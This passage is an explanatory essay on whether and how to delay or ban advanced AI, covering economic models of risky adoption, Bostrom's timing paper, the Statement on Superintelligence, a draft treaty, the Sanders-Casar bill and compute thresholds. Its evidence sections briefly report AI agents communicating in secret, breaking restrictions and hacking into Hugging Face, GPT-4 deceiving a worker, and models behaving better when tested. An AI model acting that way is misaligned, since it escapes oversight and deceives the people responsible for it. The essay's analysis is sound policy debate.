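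Suppose a government is thinking of damming a wild valley. Let b be the benefit from the dam's first year, G the later gain if the dam turns out well, L the later loss if it turns out badly, and p the probability that it turns out badly. Building now is worth b + (1 − p)G − pL. If the government waits a year and learns how the dam would turn out, it builds only in the good case, so waiting is worth (1 − p)G. Waiting is better when pL is greater than b.

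With b = $10 million, G = $100 million, L = $80 million and even odds, building now is worth $20 million and waiting is worth $50 million. If the government learned nothing during the year, waiting would cost it the first $10 million. Waiting would also cost it that amount if it could remove a bad dam for free, because it could then build at once and correct any mistake.

Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI, since researchers learn much of what they know about models by building and using them. A Project Syndicate commentary concludes that society should run more small experiments with AI while it can still limit the damage.

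### Why possible disaster favors slow adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. Each sector uses either the old technology or the new one. If a disaster strikes, sectors using the new technology suffer damage, and some cannot switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

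| Symbol | Meaning | Value in their example |
|---|---|---|
| Q_O, Q_N | A sector's yearly output with the old or the new technology | Equal at the start |
| g_O, g_N | Yearly growth of that output | 2 percent for the old; 2.6 or 3.8 percent for the new |
| μ | Current probability that the new technology will lead to a disaster | 20 percent at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if there is to be one | 5 percent, or after 20 years on average |
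| η | Probability that a sector cannot switch back after a disaster | 50 percent |
| δ | Yearly damage after a disaster, as a multiple of output with the new technology | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate, by which future output counts for less | 4 percent |

With these values, a sector should switch when

Q_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − 1)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)].

The left side is the sector's gain this year from using the new technology. On the right, μλη is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and leaves the sector stuck. The bracket is the cost of being stuck, in today's money. It equals the output the old technology would have produced plus any damage in excess of the new technology's output.

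In the example, the probability of a disaster, μ, falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent after 20 years without one and 3 percent after 40, so more and more sectors can safely switch to the new technology. If that technology grows at 2.6 percent, the formula implies that the first sectors should switch after about 18 years, and full adoption takes about 40. If it grows at 3.8 percent, the first sectors should switch after about nine years, but full adoption takes almost 60.

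This happens because the damage grows with the technology's capability. Also, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, missing a few early years matters little compared with ruining all the later ones.

The result depends on several assumptions. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero and each sector should adopt the technology as soon as it was better. If the damage were smaller than the technology's output, faster growth would speed up adoption instead of slowing it. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume, like Arrow and Fisher, that society learns at the same rate no matter how many sectors use the technology. They acknowledge that early use might speed up learning, which could justify trials in a few sectors.

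In the model, the new technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The model therefore supports keeping AI out of sensitive sectors for a time, but has little bearing on whether companies should pause training. It suggests that markets would adopt AI too fast, because companies ignore harm that falls on others. A social media company, for instance, might profit from disinformation that damages democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes that differ by sector or, failing that, a temporary ban in the sectors where AI could do the most harm.

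### Growth against extinction

Acemoglu and Lensman measure every harm as lost output. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, instead considers existential risk, which in his model is the chance that AI kills everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year raises everyone's consumption by a rate g and carries a probability r of extinction. Society should keep the AI running as long as

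r × v < g,

where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and consumption at about $40,000 per person, so v is about 6.

He sets g at 10 percent, about five times the usual American growth rate, and starts v at 6. If r is 2 percent, then r × v is 12 percent, which exceeds g, so society should switch the AI off immediately. If r is 1 percent, society should run it until v reaches 10, which happens as people grow richer and value their lives more.

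How long v takes to reach 10 depends on γ (gamma), which measures aversion to risk, or how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption grows. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. Consumption has to rise 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and brings a total extinction risk of 33 percent. At γ = 2, well-being has an upper limit. Consumption needs to rise by only 57 percent, so society runs the AI for four and a half years and accepts a 4 percent risk of extinction. At γ = 3, society stops after 2.4 years, with a risk of about 2 percent.

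In Jones's other model, people face an extinction risk only once, when they turn the AI on. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. In the columns with longer lives, AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Aversion to risk (γ) | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
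|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people who strongly dislike risk, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer life justifies a large one. Each gain in wealth benefits them less than the last, whereas a lower death rate offsets extinction risk directly because both affect their chance of dying.

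For γ = 2 and unlimited consumption, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI does not lengthen lives, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI does, because every later generation also lives longer. This is weak evidence against a short delay because Jones compares using AI now with never using it, and a society that waited ten years would still gain the longer lives for later generations.

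He acknowledges that safety work might lower the risk, and that it could then be best to wait until the risk can fall no further. He also calls his yearly risks of 1 and 2 percent "completely made up". His model treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many people would consider extinction far worse.

### Bostrom's case that delay costs lives

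In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from the fact that roughly 170,000 people die every day. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could cure diseases and reverse aging, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. He counts only the interests of people now alive, and says a full analysis would have to include more.

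His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and can expect to live another 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means x is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to the average life, the limit is 33 percent.

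When Bostrom adds the option of waiting while safety work reduces the risk, the answer depends on how fast the work goes. These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly reduction in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
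| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The reductions are proportional, so a 10 percent annual reduction lowers a 20 percent risk to 18 percent after one year. Waits are short when safety work is very fast, because the work is soon done, and often short when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little.

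The rule behind the table is to keep waiting as long as

kP > (1 − P)/40 − 1/1,400,

where P is the current risk and k is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The left side is the yearly fall in the risk. On the right, 1/40 is a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which matters only if the launch would have succeeded, hence the factor (1 − P). The small final term credits the year of life that people enjoy while they wait. In the eight-month case, the wait ends with the risk of killing everyone still at about 19 percent.

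The annual death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent, overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It gives the right average lifespan, but only about 0.75 percent of people die each year, because much of the world's population is young. Using 0.75 percent in the formula lengthens the eight-month wait to about 11 years. The true figure is somewhat lower, because people now alive would die at a higher rate as they aged. Bostrom's case for hurrying is therefore much weaker for moderate risks than his table suggests.

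In a more realistic version, Bostrom assumes that safety work speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario the risk falls at 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is then about four months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 16 months if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and more than six years if it starts at 80 percent. Bostrom's advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to develop the system quickly, then pause before fully deploying it.

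He also warns that a pause can go wrong. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help. An exemption for national security could move the work into military programs. People would also disagree about the right date, since the old and the sick have less time to wait than the young and healthy.

### Replies to Bostrom

The paper surprised readers who knew Bostrom for his earlier warnings. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, describes him as an academic who introduced many people to the idea of superintelligence and its risks. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, recalls that Bostrom once valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. Bostrom based that figure on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, and the new paper leaves them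 out.

Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts they would, because he expects most people to refuse a thousand years of life if it came with even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse.

In the online discussion of the paper, Jan Kulveit argued that people want things that a count of healthy life-years omits, such as happy lives for their children and a world that does not end. Bostrom replied that he had considered people's concern for their families, and that the wish to see their parents live longer favors a shorter delay. He said he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint as a complete moral view, but thought its implications worth working out.

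Oliver Habryka found the viewpoint, which gives future people no weight, too implausible to be worth the effort. If earlier generations had followed it, he argued, they would have gambled everything on remote chances of immortality and probably driven humanity extinct. Another commenter defended Bostrom's focus, citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad. This defense does not justify giving future people no weight, because a person can care more about the living than the unborn and still care a great deal about extinction.

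### A break-even calculation

A simpler calculation shows how much a year's delay has to achieve. Let m be the share of people who die in a year, about 0.75 percent, or roughly 60 million people. Let f be the share of those deaths that superintelligence would prevent, and P the chance that launching it today would kill everyone. A year's delay saves more of the people now alive than it costs if it cuts P by more than about

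f × m × (1 − P).

A one-year delay breaks even if it lowers P, the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone, by about 0.75 percentage points. This assumes that P is small and that a successful launch would prevent all deaths. At a P of 10 percent, the required reduction is slightly lower, at 0.68 points, because the launch might have killed the people who die during the delay. A slow rollout of cures would not change the result much, since the delay would still push every cure back by a year.

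| Assumption | Cut in the chance of catastrophe needed from one year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI prevents all deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.75 points |
| AI prevents a tenth of deaths, and only people now alive count | 0.075 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 9 future people count for each person now alive | 0.075 points |
| AI prevents all deaths, and 99 future people count for each person now alive | 0.0075 points |
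| Nobody uses the time for safety work | No delay breaks even |

If AI prevents only a tenth of deaths, the delay leads to about 6 million deaths instead of 60 million. Even that figure may overstate the loss, because most people who die in a given year are old. If AI extended their lives by only ten years or so, each of them would lose much less than the average victim of a catastrophe, who would have had about 40 years left.

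Counting future generations lowers the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living, while a year's delay would harm them very little. But it also gives more weight to other extinction risks. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that delay prolongs humanity's exposure to threats such as engineered diseases, which superintelligence might help to prevent. If those threats carried a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay would have to cut the AI risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, however many future people one counted.

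If nobody uses a delay to make AI safer, lives are lost for no benefit. The delay could even raise the risk, for instance if a less careful rival took the lead or if computing power accumulated and allowed a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterward. A pause is mostly wasted if it leaves safety researchers without funding or without access to the models.

The calculation can also be used to find the best length for a delay, because each further year must reduce the risk enough to justify waiting. Suppose the risk starts at 10 percent and safety work removes a fifth of what remains each year. The first year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, the second by 1.6 and the fifth by 0.8. The sixth would cut it by less than 0.7 points, so if AI would prevent all deaths, the best delay is five years. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the best delay is 15 years.

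Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much safety work can reduce the risk in that time, as well as on how large the risk is. To justify a year's wait, the share of the risk that safety work must remove is less than a hundredth if the risk is 50 percent, and about three-quarters if it is 1 percent. A pessimist who thinks safety research is hopeless may therefore have less reason to favor a short pause than an optimist who expects a year of research to make a large difference, though the pessimist may have good reason to want a prohibition.

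### The missing number

These models give no agreed estimate of how much risk a year of delay would remove. Acemoglu and Lensman assume a rate at which society learns, Jones leaves safety work out, and Bostrom tries rates from zero to 99 percent a year. Even Amodei and Lifland, who both want to slow AI down, disagree about how much time safety work needs.

Better testing would help, but today's uncertainty about the risk is much larger than the changes in risk being weighed. When he adds safety tests to his model, Bostrom assumes that they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. Such tests could not show whether a year's work had cut the risk by 0.75 percentage points, but they could still identify a clearly dangerous system. Bostrom therefore favors using test results to decide when to launch instead of fixing a date in advance. In his simulations, this sometimes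 shortens the wait and sometimes lengthens it, but it always gives a better expected result than a fixed pause.

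## The call to prohibit superintelligence

Bostrom would use test results to decide when to launch superintelligence. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, would instead prohibit anyone from building it until scientists and the public had agreed. Researchers have since drafted a treaty that would impose such a ban, and two American lawmakers have introduced a bill.

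### The statement and its signers

The single-sentence statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause. The new prohibition has no end date, so it could not expire before anyone had solved the safety problem. In the short run, it would restrict companies less than the pause, because they could keep training larger models as long as they stopped short of superintelligence.

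What the prohibition would cover depends on how superintelligence is defined. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), written for the institute, defines it as AI capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks. The introduction above the statement uses a stricter definition, under which the AI must significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A model that beat every human at two-thirds of cognitive tasks would be illegal under Hardin's definition but legal under the introduction's.

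The first signers included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, evangelical leaders and an adviser to the pope. Steve Bannon, a former White House adviser to Donald Trump, signed alongside Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The institute launched the statement with hundreds of signatures, and the total passed 100,000 before the end of 2025.

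Not all the signers expect the ban to end. Bengio describes what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". The actor Stephen Fry thinks superintelligence would by definition be a power nobody could understand or control. If he is right, scientists could never agree that it was safe. Russell denies that the proposal is "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. But until someone knows how to provide those measures, a law based on the statement would have the same effect as a ban.

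### Who could decide that the conditions are met

The statement does not specify who would certify a scientific consensus or measure public consent. Governments could do either in several ways, but each has an obvious weakness.

| Condition | Possible test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | A survey of AI researchers | Someone has to choose whom to ask and what share is enough |
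| Scientific consensus | An international panel that reviews the evidence | Governments choose the members and may bargain over the conclusions |
| Scientific consensus | A regulator's decision | One agency's judgment replaces a consensus |
| Public consent | Opinion polls | Answers change with the wording and the news |
| Public consent | A referendum or a vote in parliament | It binds one country, while the risk falls on all of them |
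| Public consent | A panel of residents who hear evidence | A few dozen people speak for everyone else |

The biologists at Asilomar, who included many of the field's leaders, settled their question with a vote. AI scientists would find that harder because many of the people who know the most about frontier models work for the companies that want to build them, and outsiders see only part of the evidence, as METR's redacted report on Anthropic showed. Independent scientists could not reach a meaningful consensus on safety without much better access.

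Scientists would also be making a forecast about a system that nobody had built, and "safely" is partly a value judgment. Suppose nine in ten researchers agreed that a planned system had a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. They would have a consensus about the risk, but some would call it acceptable and others monstrous. Charles Jones's figures for the highest extinction risk worth taking ran from about 2 percent to 95 percent. Scientists have no special authority to decide which level is acceptable, so even the first condition depends partly on what the public will accept.

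Whether the public consents to superintelligence may depend on which country's public is asked. In an American poll that the institute published with the statement, 64 percent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable. But a superintelligence built in California would affect everyone. Suppose 70 percent of 340 million Americans voted to go ahead and 60 percent of 1.45 billion Indians voted against. The proposal would pass in the United States but lose by 54 percent to 46 if the two countries' votes were combined.

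Consent to superintelligence may also be impossible to withdraw. Voters who regret approving a power plant can elect a government that closes it, as Germans did, but they may have no such option once a system more capable than their government is running. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority on one day, though a higher threshold could let a determined minority keep the ban in place forever. Because the call doesn't specify who decides or what threshold applies, a government that wanted superintelligence could declare both conditions met, and one that did not could always cite a dissenting scientist to argue that they had not been.

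### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a prohibition want developers to prove that superintelligence would be safe before they build it. Yudkowsky and Soares make the most sweeping case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can reliably tell from a trained model's parameters what it will pursue in new circumstances. They think a good record with weaker systems is not enough, because they expect nobody to survive a superintelligence's first failure.

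If regulators had to prove that superintelligence is dangerous, the most convincing proof would be an accident. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another "warning shot". Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. The argument is strongest for harms that governments could not correct afterwards. If a chatbot gives bad tax advice, a government can wait for complaints before writing a rule.

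The companies have already accepted part of the burden of proof. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, points out that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would halt development if their systems became too capable for them to operate safely, and that Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These promises left each company to decide for itself whether it had reached that point. A law that put the burden of proof on developers would give that decision to someone else.

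How hard the burden would be to meet depends on what counts as proof. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and a rate below one in a million takes about three million. The result holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model does not behave better when it detects a test. Testing alone cannot give the required assurance about a system that might seize an opportunity that arises only once. Developers would need to explain from the system's internal workings why it would not do so, and today's methods do not allow that.

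Opponents can use the same arithmetic to argue that the burden amounts to a permanent ban. A drug company can meet its burden by testing a new medicine on a few hundred volunteers, then a few thousand, before selling it to millions. Nobody has an equivalent trial for a system whose worst failure would reach people who never volunteered. A permanent ban would also give up whatever cures superintelligence could bring, and a ban in one country might let another take the lead. *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a post in which the virologist Angela Rasmussen objects to banning things over hypothetical risks while real ones go unaddressed.

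The alternative to proof in advance is liability, which makes companies pay for harm afterward. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, debated the ban in a discussion moderated by the podcast host Liron Shapira. They covered both liability and an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves American medicines. Liability spares a company from proving a negative, and it encourages care wherever a court could order the company to pay. But it gives too little protection against the largest disasters. Nobody could sue after an extinction, and a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its owners lose nothing more once the damage passes $1 trillion.

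Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, opposes a permanent ban on all research into superhuman AI but still wants developers to carry the burden of proof. He recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, that would allow narrow tools and systems well below the frontier to go ahead. More capable systems could follow only after their developers had shown "with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because a high bar would give companies a reason to do the research needed to meet it. The incentive works only if the authority can say in advance what evidence would satisfy it, since companies gain nothing by looking for evidence if none would be accepted.

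### A treaty that limits the ingredients

A ban also needs rules that inspectors can apply. Nobody can tell whether a half-trained model will become a superintelligence, so a law can either list forbidden abilities or restrict the resources developers need to produce them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, took the second approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from November 2025. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition.

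The main limits apply to the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. These numbers are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Size of the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Allowed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed if declared and monitored |
| More than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
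| More than 10^23 operations of further training on an existing model | Forbidden |

The upper limit is far below the amount of computation used to train frontier models. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones of that size.

To enforce these limits, governments would track AI chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to be kept in a declared and monitored facility. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, running at half their top speed, would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. Someone with 16 unregistered chips could therefore run small experiments but would need years to break the main limit.

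The parties would not have to trust one another, because inspectors would track chips from the factory, visit data centers and check what the chips were doing. Governments would add their own intelligence gathering and protect whistleblowers. The draft also forbids research that would make training much more efficient or help people evade the inspectors. A more efficient method could otherwise let a small, legal training run produce a dangerous model.

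A country that broke the treaty's rules, or stayed out of the treaty and built a dangerous system, would face escalating pressure that could end in an attack on its facilities. Yudkowsky had defended such attacks in 2023. The threat is plausible against a weak state with one large data center. Attacking a nuclear power could start a war that the treaty's supporters would need to avoid, so the draft depends on both Washington and Beijing wanting it. The draft acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist.

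### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The American bill combines limits on abilities with a limit on training. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced it on September 3, 2026, and introduced the text on September 23 with Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. His office cited the July incident in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents communicated in secret and broke their restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it.

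The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause work on advanced AI. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), a system counts as superintelligence if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. It would start immediately and end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

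After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would submit plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department would also work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence.

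*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the plan, adds that the department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, oversee the removal of dangerous abilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", losing its right to exist.

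The bill's lifting conditions differ from those in the 2025 statement. Its ban on superintelligence has none, so only a new act of Congress could end it, even if scientists and the public were ready. Its pause ends once a department has its staff and rules in place. An administration that liked AI could fill the posts quickly and write weak rules, while one that disliked the department could leave posts empty and prolong the pause by accident. A better condition would specify what the rules had to achieve, such as making systems pass independent tests before training resumes.

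Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach. Marcus warned that the ban ignored how hard it is to compare AI with human abilities, and that authoritarians could exploit its loose wording.

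The bill, S. 5493, has not become law. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce it in January 2027. Democrats will then control both houses, but Trump could veto it. He told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI.

### Whether the bill would ban today's models

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he hopes the technology will lead to medical breakthroughs. But the bill's text may cover the best models already in use.

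The definition of superintelligence is the less certain route. The sponsors' summary covered systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. The introduced bill covers only systems that exceed human performance in most domains or tasks. Neither version specifies whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert. On the day Sanders announced the plan, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that equals human reasoning. A frontier model would probably outperform an average adult on written questions in most subjects. It is less clear how it would compare with the leading specialist in each field, or how it would do on tasks that need a body.

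The bill's list of warning signs is a much bigger problem. The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, counts six such characteristics and notes that a single one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

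| Listed characteristic | Evidence about current models |
|---|---|
| Can automate or greatly accelerate AI research | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| Can get around restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Can deceive humans | GPT-4, when prompted, tricked a worker into solving a CAPTCHA in 2023 |

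The list also includes helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and a system's ability to modify its own functions. Reason bases its case mainly on the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". The bill covers systems that automate research as well as those that "greatly" accelerate it, so the case does not depend on whether a doubling counts as "greatly". The article is right that, on an ordinary reading, the clause would make leading models illegal to possess as soon as the law took effect, whereas the bill's pause would only stop the next ones.

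A court might read the clause more narrowly, since the department's power to supervise the removal of dangerous abilities suggests that the sponsors expected companies to repair some models instead of destroying them. Companies could not safely rely on that reading. The penalties also cover reckless violations, in which someone ignores a risk of breaking the law without intending to break it. Executives would have to guess whether a model that writes code well "could lead to" superintelligence, and they would risk prison if they guessed wrong. Congress could fix much of this by setting a measurable level for each ability and giving companies time to bring existing models below it.

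Casar has since turned to a narrower idea. On November 6, a day after METR published its estimate, he posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement. He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" on this might attract Republican support, and that the restriction should last until people had better control of the situation. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the larger bill, which uses the term once and never defines it. A usable definition would have to distinguish an AI system that runs a research program from a coding assistant that fixes a line of code, and companies now use AI for nearly everything in between.

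### How compute thresholds erode

A compute threshold avoids these arguments about abilities because inspectors can count operations. But the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, as researchers find better training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

If a capability takes C operations today, after t years it takes C/6^t. Take a dangerous capability that needs 10^26 operations now:

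| Years from now | Operations needed | Covered by the bill's pause (10^25)? | Forbidden by the draft treaty (10^24)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No |

The compute needed for the capability falls below the bill's threshold after about 15 months and below the treaty's main limit after about 31. Lowering the limit tenfold therefore gains only about another 15 months. To keep pace, a regulator would have to cut the threshold by about 14 percent every month. After two years, a limit that began at 10^25 would fall to 2.8 × 10^23, slightly less than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. By then the rule would apply to many universities and small firms as well as the frontier companies.

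Some thresholds appear to have already become too high to cover every frontier model. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Those models would fall below the 10^26 threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. Kaplan did not say how far below 10^26 they were, so they could still exceed the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill.

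He also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute have typically been too high. A regulator who relied on such estimates might think a threshold covered models that actually fell below it, so the law would need to make companies report the true figures and let inspectors check them. Anthropic has an interest in the subject because it would have to obey any new limit, but the disclosure is still evidence that a fixed threshold may not keep working.

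The sixfold rate might not continue under a ban, because researchers discover many improvements by trying them in large training runs, which a ban would stop. The treaty's restrictions on research would slow the erosion further. Kaplan himself calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because companies need it for thousands of experiments and the final training run. A limit on a company's total chips would therefore slow progress more reliably than a limit on the size of one run.

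### Whether enforcement needs a surveillance state

Falling compute requirements also affect how much monitoring a ban would need. At the DealBook Summit in New York on November 18, 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, answered that enforcing such a pause would take "an exhaustive surveillance state", according to *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026).

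Hendrycks had once preferred narrow technical rules, but he said the companies had blocked them for years and that a "more blunt intervention" was now necessary. His pause would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to existing models and use the time to make them more reliable, close security holes and help protect critical infrastructure.

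Hodak's objection is weak against a pause on today's biggest training runs. Such runs need tens of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much electricity as a town, and only a few firms can make the chips. Inspectors would watch those firms and perhaps a few hundred sites, and would have no reason to read anyone's email or search anyone's home. Governments already track uranium without watching every citizen.

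Hendrycks's exemption for selling access makes the inspectors' work harder. A company could use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a forbidden model, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Such inspections would intrude on companies' trade secrets and perhaps on customers' data, but much less on the general public.

The objection grows stronger the longer a ban lasts. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, the same model would take about 2,800 chips after two years and 77 after four. A government can find 100,000 chips from their electricity use alone, but to find 77 it would need a register of nearly every chip sold and the power to search ordinary offices. The treaty would restrict research to slow these efficiency gains, but inspectors would then have to monitor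 what scientists study and publish, which comes closer to what Hodak fears.

A ban of a few years could therefore work with inspections of large data centers, but one lasting decades would probably require control over research or small collections of chips. Supporters can reply that a government might also use superintelligence to watch everyone, so allowing it would not secure privacy either. That is a fair point about the stakes, but inspectors would be just as hard to restrain. A law could limit them by requiring a judge's approval to search anything other than declared facilities and by forbidding the use of what they find for other purposes.

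### A global moratorium call and a lawsuit

Other opponents of frontier AI want to stop work already under way. In September 2026 the Business and Human Rights Centre, which tracks companies' human rights records, publicized an appeal for a worldwide halt to frontier AI in *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The appeal goes further than the 2025 statement, which covers only superintelligence. At the end of the month the center also published an opinion piece, *A global moratorium is the only path to avoid AI apocalypse*. The appeal has no legal force, and by early December no government had imposed such a moratorium.

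The American consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits have gone to court instead. On November 12, 2026, they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. The suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

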